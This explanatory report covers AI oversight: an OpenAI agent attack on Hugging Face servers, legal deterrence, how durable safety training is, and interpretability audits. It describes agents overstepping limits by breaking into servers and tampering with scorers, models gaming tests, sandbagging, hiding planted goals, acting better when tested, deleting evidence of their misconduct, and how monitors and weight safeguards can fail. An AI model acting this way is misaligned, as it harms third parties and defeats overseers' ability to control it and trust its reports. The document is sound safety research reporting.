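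A law could at least require a thorough investigation afterwards. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but the agreed questions excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR has called for investigations that cover both, and The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months.

### More than people can read

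Even a regulator with full access would have struggled to follow the attack as it happened. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all.

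The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

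Running many agents also makes a rare failure likely to happen somewhere. Let *p* be the chance that one agent does something seriously wrong, and *n* the number of agents. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a company runs 20,000 agents and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 86%. The failures in July were worse because they were not independent. One agent set up the main message board, and hundreds of others then found it and joined in.

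Rules can reduce how much of agents' activity people need to read, though no rule will enable people to read all of it. A regulator could limit how many agents a company runs at once, require human approval for the riskiest actions, or insist on automated monitors that can halt a run. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would probably have been fast enough in July, when more than 11 hours passed between the agents first obtaining secrets from a Hugging Face server and first running commands on one.

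A faster attack would leave less time for human judgement, and OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically. Oversight of fast agents is therefore possible, but it depends increasingly on other models, which must also be trustworthy. The monitors also rely on the agents' written reasoning, which might not be informative if a model recognised the monitoring or concealed a goal.

Training could reduce the burden on the monitors. An agent that stopped and reported an impossible task would have had no reason to look for other agents or attack the scorer. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, and trains them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It has not yet shown that these habits hold in another long, difficult test.

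### Why punishment does not deter software

Laws also work when nobody is watching, because people fear punishment. Suppose someone would gain *G* from a crime, and faces a penalty *F* with probability *q*. If fear is all that restrains them, they will obey the law when

*qF* > *G*.

A government can raise *q* by hiring more police, or raise *F* with longer prison sentences. Neither gives an AI agent a reason to stop, because the agent has no savings or freedom to lose and a longer sentence does not change its weights.

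Courts can punish the agent's owner instead, which works well if the owner can foresee and control what the agent does. OpenAI had good reasons to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which embarrassed the company and delayed its research. The threat of a large fine might have persuaded the company to extend its monitors to the tests sooner. But once the tests were running without them, no penalty for OpenAI could have influenced the agents.

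The threat of punishment also fails to deter an owner who expects to get away with a crime. A human accountant told to falsify the books might refuse or go to the police, partly out of fear of prison. An AI agent that followed every instruction would falsify them without reporting the owner.

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review* by O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes building AI agents that refuse illegal actions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent has to obey the law regardless of the employer's orders, so the employer cannot profit by passing the harm on to someone else.

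One objection to relying on existing laws is that legislators wrote them for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action can be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents could learn to get around rules against financial market manipulation. An agent that obeyed every current law could still do damage that no legislator had foreseen, and the remedy is to change the law.

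Many crimes also depend on the offender's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to software. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. If no person planned the attack, and a court cannot say what an agent intended, it may be unclear whether anyone committed a crime.

This is a bigger problem for a court deciding whom to punish than for an agent deciding what to do. A developer could train an agent to check whether an action would be illegal if a person did it knowingly, and to consult a human when the answer is unclear. Breaking into another company's servers is an easy case, and some of OpenAI's agents got it right.

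Penalties that affect an AI agent's score can evidently deter it. METR describes an agent that gave up a plan to tamper with the scorer because it estimated that the plan was too likely to make it fail its task. But developers have to train agents to respond this way before they act. This deterrence is therefore a form of work inside the model, and it supports the case for law-following AI.

More seriously, many of the agents in July already recognised that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and still considered going ahead. Teaching such a model more law would not have helped much, because it did not reliably act on what it already knew. Someone who stole a law-following model could also try to train it to stop following the law.

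The proposal still needs outside enforcement, since a developer could claim that its agents obey the law without testing whether they do. Market pressure is also unlikely to make developers test them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a prediction by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were a credible way to make them safe. The paper notes that this prediction has not come true. Companies already use agents without that assurance, so a government that wants agents to obey the law will probably have to require it.

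## How well do safeguards built into a model's weights hold?

Safeguards in the weights stay with a model when someone copies it, but they also have to survive further training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and companies fine-tune these models on their own documents. Developers also keep training their own models between versions. Outsiders who have the weights can often undo the safeguards.

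How long a safeguard lasts depends on its type. A developer can train a model to behave well, correct its activations while it runs, or keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. The last method has so far withstood the most retraining, but it works only for some dangers.

### Training a model to behave well

Developers usually start by training the model on examples. Suppose a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The developer writes a polite correction, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. After thousands of such examples, the model also corrects mistakes that weren't in them.

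A developer can instead start from written principles, such as "do not flatter the user". A model drafts answers, checks them against the principles and rewrites them, and the developer trains on the rewritten versions. Both methods give the model a tendency to answer in one way rather than another.

This kind of training can now reduce a known fault quickly, and AI agents can do much of the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included flattery, deception, giving in to jailbreaks and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any result. Once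 a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and tried again.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that told the truth in 40% of test cases before training and 70% afterwards would have closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five sets of tests. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one set shows no improvement. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

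The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also helped on tests the agents didn't know about, and the methods chosen for a further trial worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic, where two of the three authors work, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents did less well on flattery, closing less than 30% of the gap in the runs that Chen and colleagues used to test parts of their setup.

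The comparison with people is tilted in the agents' favour, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. A more informative trial used a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training. That version then scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten faults. The released model, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%.

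The agents could work only on faults that somebody already knew how to measure. When they trained against a single set of tests, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could also contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that a model is safe.

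Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and other research gives reason to doubt that they would. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an unwanted behavior into a model, removed it, and measured how easily it returned (*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*).

Researchers taught GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions. If a question came with a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given a certain answer, the model would choose that answer even though it was wrong. On questions it could answer correctly without a hint, it switched to the planted answer 70% of the time. Training on 1,000 honest worked answers cut this rate to 5.9%. The researchers then trained the repaired model on 2,000 of the cheating examples, and the rate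 rose to 35.5%. In a separate test, they trained the repaired model on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems, and the rate rose to 11.1%, though nothing in those problems encouraged cheating.

One likely reason is that ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. A model may learn to open with a refusal without learning how to stop halfway through a harmful reply. To address this, He and colleagues took cheating answers, cut them off at random points, and rewarded the model for recovering from there. This method, called PEARL, reduced cheating to 2.0%. The rate rose to only 4.1% after the unrelated problems, but to 21.8% after the 2,000 cheating examples. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ordinary training on honest answers held up better than PEARL against the same 2,000 examples.

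More of the same safety training may not make safeguards hold better. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained to be safe quickly lost that behaviour when researchers then trained them on unsafe answers, and models trained to misbehave quickly improved when trained on harmless ones. This "rebound" was rapid however long the first round of training had lasted.

Fixing one fault can also make another worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines methods that train a model to be more consistent with itself. Two of them reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system, in 80% of runs. But every method increased flattery more often than it reduced it. A developer that checked only for reward hacking would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in flattery.

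### When narrow training has broad effects

Later training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that weren't about programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) and found that training on wrong advice about health, law or personal finance could also cause it. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which is worrying because people are less likely to notice subtle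 errors in a training set.

Later experiments measured how often models fine-tuned on narrow data give misaligned answers to questions on other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on narrow sets of medical, financial and sports examples respectively. The researchers asked each model 168 questions outside its subject, repeating each question eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. He et al. repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-OSS-20B and found a rate of 29.5% on eight questions from the original work. Researchers often choose such questions because they tend to draw out bad answers, so the rates in everyday use would probably be lower.

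One explanation, discussed in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), is that the new training may make a model forget its earlier safety training and fall back on patterns from pre-training. But forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

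It is less clear how often this happens by accident. Wang and colleagues found that human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on chemistry answers from an online forum. Answers that readers had voted down caused more broad misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some. They also varied the training schedule, but found no schedule that did much less damage elsewhere while teaching a model to give risky financial advice equally well.

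The damage is easy to repair, at least at first. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. A study by He and colleagues used general safety examples to reduce GPT-OSS-20B's misalignment rate from 29.5% to 3.83%, but the rate climbed back to 14.82% after the repaired model was trained on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With PEARL, the rate stayed below 2%. This is the best evidence so far that a trained disposition can be made to last. However, PEARL requires a known fault to train against, and a developer may not know what the next round of training will damage.

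Emergent misalignment is another reason to tie a safety claim to one version of a model. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a model gives sound answers to people in distress, and in April the developer trains it on new code, some of it badly flawed. Although the code has nothing to do with people in distress, the March result may no longer hold, and the developer would have to repeat the test to find out.

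### Correcting activations while the model runs

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the activations as the model computes them. This is called steering. Researchers first record the activations *h* at one layer of the network, both when the model shows a trait and when it does not. Subtracting one average from the other gives a steering direction:

*v* = mean(*h* with trait) − mean(*h* without trait).

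While the model answers a new question, they add a multiple of that direction:

*h′* = *h* + *a*·*v*.

A positive *a* strengthens the trait and a negative *a* weakens it. For example, if a layer had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) in flattering answers and (1, 2) in frank ones, the direction would be the difference, (4, 0). Steering with an *a* of −0.5 would then change a new answer's activations from (4, 3) to (2, 3), moving the first number closer to the frank average without changing the second. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

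Choosing the steering strength, *a*, is a compromise between changing a model's behaviour and keeping its text coherent. *Persona Matters* (2026), which steers models that write and mark short school answers, uses a strength of 2 because the change is visible and the text usually stays coherent. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) notes that steering works better on some prompts than on others and can push a model too far.

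*Persona Vectors*, published in 2025 with Anthropic's involvement, applied this approach to character traits. It found directions for traits such as flattery and a tendency to make things up, according to Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), who built on it in *The Assistant Axis*. Researchers could use these directions to adjust the traits and to detect changes in character that fine-tuning had caused.

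Steering also helps to explain emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o that they linked to toxic characters. Steering the normal model towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the damaged models away from it suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar effects in four open-weight models. Steering along a single direction made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. So bad fine-tuning may partly work by bringing out a character the model already learned from its original training text.

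Lu and colleagues studied the helpful assistant character that developers want models to play. They had models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Models tended to drift away from the assistant end of this axis when users confided emotional troubles or pressed the models about their own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

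To prevent this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position along the axis. If *v* has a length of 1, the position of the activations is ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, the result of multiplying the matching numbers in *h* and *v* and adding them up. When the position falls below a threshold *τ*, the software moves the activations back to it:

*h′* = *h* + (*τ* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩)·*v*.

Lu and colleagues set a threshold for activations in several neighbouring layers of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, and raised any activation below the threshold to meet it. With a threshold of 5, for example, an activation at position 3 moves up by 2, while one at position 6 does not change. They tested the models on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by assigning the model a character. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional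 intelligence.

That is a large improvement for a small intervention, but about 40% of the harmful responses remained, and the test covered only one family of jailbreaks. The intervention may also need adjusting for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes calibrating the steering strength separately for each language tested.

The bigger weakness is that Lu and colleagues' threshold is a rule in the software that runs the model and does not change the weights. Steering changes the model's internals, but copying the weights does not copy the steering, just as it would not copy a filter on the model's answers.

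Researchers can make the effect last longer by intervening during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes removing a group of persona directions from a model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tune. This cut the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. A company could use such a method to avoid damaging its own model, but it would not stop someone who wanted the damage, because whoever does the fine-tuning decides whether to use it.

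### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Some harmful tasks require specific knowledge. A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious cannot explain it, even if it does not refuse. Developers can try to remove such knowledge by filtering dangerous text out of the training data, or by training the finished model to lose what it has learned, which is called unlearning.

Unlearning takes less computation because the developer does not have to train a new model from scratch. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step and adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less likely, but it can badly damage the model. When He et al. used it to remove the cheating habit from Qwen3-4B, cheating fell to 0.6%, but only because the model had become useless on the questions with hints, answering fewer than 1% of them correctly.

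Subtler methods avoid much of that damage but still tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Fine-tuning often adds new behaviour but leaves the old abilities intact, and a little more fine-tuning can expose them again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that several hundred steps of further training (each step is one adjustment of the weights), or fewer, consistently undid the existing safeguards.

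They therefore tried filtering the training text. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small model checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

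The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. In one version of the test, which scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

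O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the knowledge back into the filtered models. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated "circuit breaking". That method trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful material.

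Three hundred million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text the models originally learned from, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is not much in absolute terms. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good material to train on. The collection they used, along with its test questions and similar sets for other subjects, had cost more than $200,000 to make. They add that a better attack might recover more than theirs did.

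The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and had little ability by current standards, so its results don't show how well filtering works on larger ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the model's other knowledge. For their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. The researchers could still train the filtered models to behave appropriately when asked about medicine, so ignorance of a subject does not prevent a model from learning to refuse questions about it.

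Filtering has worked much less well on bad behaviour. Vetter and colleagues traced the directions behind emergent misalignment to web pages about villains and domination, but removing those pages may not prevent the problem. O'Brien and colleagues review experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suggest that facts about a virus are precise and appear in few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost anywhere. A model may also need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

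### One filtered model after its release

Suppose a developer trains a model on data filtered as in *Deep Ignorance*, teaches it to refuse weapons requests, and publishes the weights. A novice then uses a deceptive prompt to get past the refusals and asks how to make a virus spread more easily. The model answers, but its training data lacked the information needed for a useful answer. The filter therefore protects against this novice even though the refusals failed. But it does not protect against dangers outside its list of terms, such as help with hacking.

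A month later, a hospital fine-tunes the model on thousands of patient letters. If the letters contain no weapons-related biology, the model should still lack that knowledge, as it did after the training on encyclopaedia articles. Its refusals may weaken, and if many of the letters contain bad medical advice, it may begin to misbehave on other subjects too. It could become more willing to help with a weapon without knowing any more about how to make one.

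A hostile group could try to teach the model what the filter removed. The filter only makes this harder, since the group needs suitable texts and people who can judge them. That may stop a lone novice, but probably not a state weapons programme. The protection also has to fail only once, because a group that succeeded could publish its version for others to download.

Finally, someone could connect the original filtered model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this situation with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could use information they had never learned. The filter therefore offers no protection for information the search tool can find.

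With circuit breaking added, models resisted answering even when given the passage. But no combination of safeguards held once the researchers had also retrained the model on dangerous material.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool adds little danger, because a person could use the same tool directly. This is persuasive when the search returns a fact that anyone can understand, but less so when it returns a technical paper that a novice couldn't follow, since a capable model could explain it.

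The same weakness can be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. The developer could train the model without the dangerous material and keep that material in a separate database open only to vetted researchers. If the weights are published, whoever runs a copy decides what the model can read.

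## What can inspecting a model's internals reveal?

A developer who has trained a model to behave well may not be able to tell whether the training worked by talking to the model. A model that has learned both to flatter people and to deny doing so will deny it when asked. Other habits appear only in situations that no tester thinks to create. The model's activations might still reveal such habits. Since 2025, researchers have tested this idea by deliberately hiding behaviour in models and having other people, or AI agents, look for it. Inspecting the internals has revealed things that conversation missed, but no method has done so reliably.

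### Four tools and how to misread them

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small formula that turns the activations at one layer of the network into a score. To build one that detects dishonesty, researchers run the model on honest and dishonest statements and record its activations, *h*, each time. They then choose a weight for each activation (together called *w*) and one extra number, *b*, so that

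score = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

comes out near 1 for the dishonest statements and near 0 for the honest ones. Here *w*·*h* is a weighted sum, like the one a neuron computes. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), turns any total *x* into a number between 0 and 1. If a layer had two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and a *b* of −1, the total would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of about 0.73.

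The score of 0.73 measures how closely these activations resemble the ones from the dishonest training statements. It doesn't mean there is a 73% chance that the model is lying. If the dishonest statements were also longer than the honest ones, the probe may have learned to detect length.

A probe can find only what the investigator has already thought of. For more open-ended searches, researchers use a sparse autoencoder. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts and means little by itself. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of directions from a long list, called features:

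*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a direction and each *f* is its strength. Researchers train the autoencoder to match *h* closely while keeping almost every *f* at zero, so only a few features are active at once. They then look at the passages where a feature is strongest and give the feature a label, such as "fake or suspicious content".

The investigator gets a list of labels for each word of a text, but can easily read too much into them. Each label is someone's guess at what a feature represents, based on a sample of passages. A feature labelled "deception" might be active because the model is lying, or because it is summarising a novel about a liar. The sum also only approximates *h*, and may leave out information the investigator needs.

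An activation oracle is a copy of a model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary sentences. They insert an activation from the model under investigation into the copy's first layer and ask, for example, whether the investigated model believes it is being tested. The answer comes from the copy, so it is not a confession by the investigated model, and it will sound fluent even if the copy is guessing.

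Probes, features and oracles all find patterns that accompany a behaviour but may not cause it. Researchers can check for a causal link with steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs. If subtracting a "this is a test" direction makes a model behave worse, its recognition of tests was probably helping it behave well. But a large enough change in any direction can break a model, so careful researchers also try random directions of the same strength. The "this is a test" direction might also contain some of the model's ethics, and subtracting those would cause bad behaviour even if recognising tests had no effect.

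### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Let *c* be the share of bad cases that the probe catches, *f* the share of harmless cases that set it off by mistake, and *r* the share of all cases that are bad. The share of alarms that are right is

*cr* / (*cr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

If one in 10,000 conversations at a company is bad, a million conversations include 100 bad ones. A probe that catches 95% of bad conversations and has a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 95 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 1% of its 10,094 alarms would be correct.

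The probe is still useful because it cuts a million conversations to about 10,000, which a slower, more expensive check can then examine. If the second check were equally accurate and its errors occurred independently of the probe's, about 90 real cases and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half of the flagged conversations would be real cases. The second check would help much less if the same odd writing style caused errors in both.

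The calculation changes when a test checks whether a whole model has a hidden goal. If one model in 20 had one, 83% of the alarms from a test with the same accuracy would be correct, but nobody knows the real proportion. To establish a false-alarm rate of 1%, researchers would also need hundreds of models that they knew had no hidden goal, and the experiments so far have used a handful.

### Searching for planted behaviour

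In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors ran such a game with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, reward hacking, and to conceal it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is a good result, but it concerns one model. The game included no innocent models built to mislead the teams, so it could not show how often they would wrongly accuse one.

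Human teams are also hard to assemble, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a version in which an AI agent investigates. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on example chats and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour.

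Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method trained a model on its own confessions, rewritten to remove the revealing parts. A stricter method also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models to investigate.

The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation and write that model's standing instructions, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. It did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

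With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. Another AI model wrote a variety of opening passages, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Training had discouraged the target from confessing in its replies as an assistant, but may have had less effect on plain text. Two other black-box tools, which also used varied inputs generated by another AI model, passed 50%. One made the target write the user's next message, and the other made it begin its reply with supplied words.

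Tools that used the internals helped much less, and whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the behaviour was planted | How confessions were discouraged | Average effect of five white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Rewritten answers | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example chats | Rewritten answers | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Invented documents | Rewritten answers and penalties | Down 3.5 percentage points |
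| Example chats | Rewritten answers and penalties | Down 3.8 percentage points |

Even on the easiest models (top row), the plain-text tool reached 86.6%. On the hardest (bottom row), no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Inspecting internals helped more with some behaviours than the averages suggest. One behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, appeared only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On the version in the top row, the agent found it in one run out of 16 using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

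These results may overstate how well every method works. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's internals, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually in ordinary training. However, the agent often used the tools badly, which is a reason to expect better results from the same tools in future.

### Having the evidence and using it

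Some tools in *AuditBench* did well when the researchers judged their output directly but did not help the agent meant to use them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The simplest cause was that the agent often left tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered a basic form of text completion, the agent never tried it. Much of the advantage of the best black-box tools came from automating text completion, which gave the agent many examples without it having to request them.

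Steering a target towards honesty often made it claim faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those instead of the real one. With this tool, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

Sometimes the evidence was sound but the agent failed to understand it. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The right explanation is easy to check once somebody has suggested it, but the agent had to think of it first.

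People have similar difficulties. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. A developer could release a model with too few safeguards if it sandbagged on a test of weapons knowledge. In the game, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging.

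Two of the five models were doing badly on purpose. Cedar was a large model that imitated a much smaller one unless its input contained a password. Oak underperformed only in hacking exercises. The other three were not holding back ability, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so the blue team overestimated its abilities.

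The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three innocent models and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed.

The probes had flagged Cedar, which scored high on many different tests even though its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. The team had built the probes by instructing each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recording its activations. But double negatives also set off the probes, so Baobab looked deceptive as well. Maple's scores seemed high because the team had compared them with too small a sample of ordinary conversation. The probes failed a basic check on Oak, and the team rightly ignored them there. Because there were so many alarms it couldn't interpret, the team gave little weight to the important one, Cedar's.

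In a second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer sharply raised its scores, even on other tests, and the team identified it. The team also cleared Maple but became less suspicious of Oak, so only two of its five verdicts were right. Taylor and colleagues count that as worse than chance. Some innocent models had improved after the same kind of training, which made the improvements hard to interpret.

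This game had only one blue team and a few models, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The red team also trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models did not plan it in their written reasoning, where a real sandbagger's plan might be visible. The game does show that an inspector needs to know how a probe behaves on models that have strange habits but are not sandbagging. The one trusted model that the blue team had for comparison was not enough.

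### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the results a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Inspecting the internals of a commercial model has helped most with this problem, known as evaluation awareness.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes a test of 100 invented situations in which the model could do something harmful and probably get away with it. The model did nothing harmful in any of them, but in more than 80 it wrote that the situation might be a test. Anthropic also compared the model's internals at different stages of training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger.

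To find out whether this recognition was producing the good behaviour, Anthropic's researchers suppressed it by steering the model away from certain directions in its activations. Some directions were features from a sparse autoencoder, and others came from pairs of sentences. For example, they recorded the activations for a statement that the AI was undergoing a test, and subtracted those for a statement that it was having a conversation. They repeated the 100 situations while steering the model away from each direction.

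Steering along each direction made the model mention testing less often. Some directions also made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of the situations, although most produced rates between 1% and 5% or had no effect. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features with the same strength, and the model never misbehaved. The misbehavior therefore does not seem to come merely from disturbing the model.

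In one situation, the model found evidence of its own misconduct in a company's files and learned of a maintenance window in which it could delete the files without leaving a record. It normally refused to delete them, and it did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the directions, it deleted the files. Its recognition of the test may therefore have affected its behaviour without appearing in its text.

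Part of the model's good behaviour still seems to be genuine. Even with its recognition suppressed, it misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same situations without any steering. In separate tests about sabotaging research, suppression raised the new model's misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for the older model. In tests about financial crime, suppression made no difference. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training reacted much more strongly to suppression and sometimes did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

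Anthropic points out that noticing a test might remind a model of its principles, so the model may not have been scheming to impress its testers. The steering may also have damaged its reasoning, since the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. The figure of 8% or 9% comes from the most effective directions, so it is probably higher than the typical effect. But a developer that had looked only at behaviour would have recorded zero harmful actions without knowing how far to trust that number.

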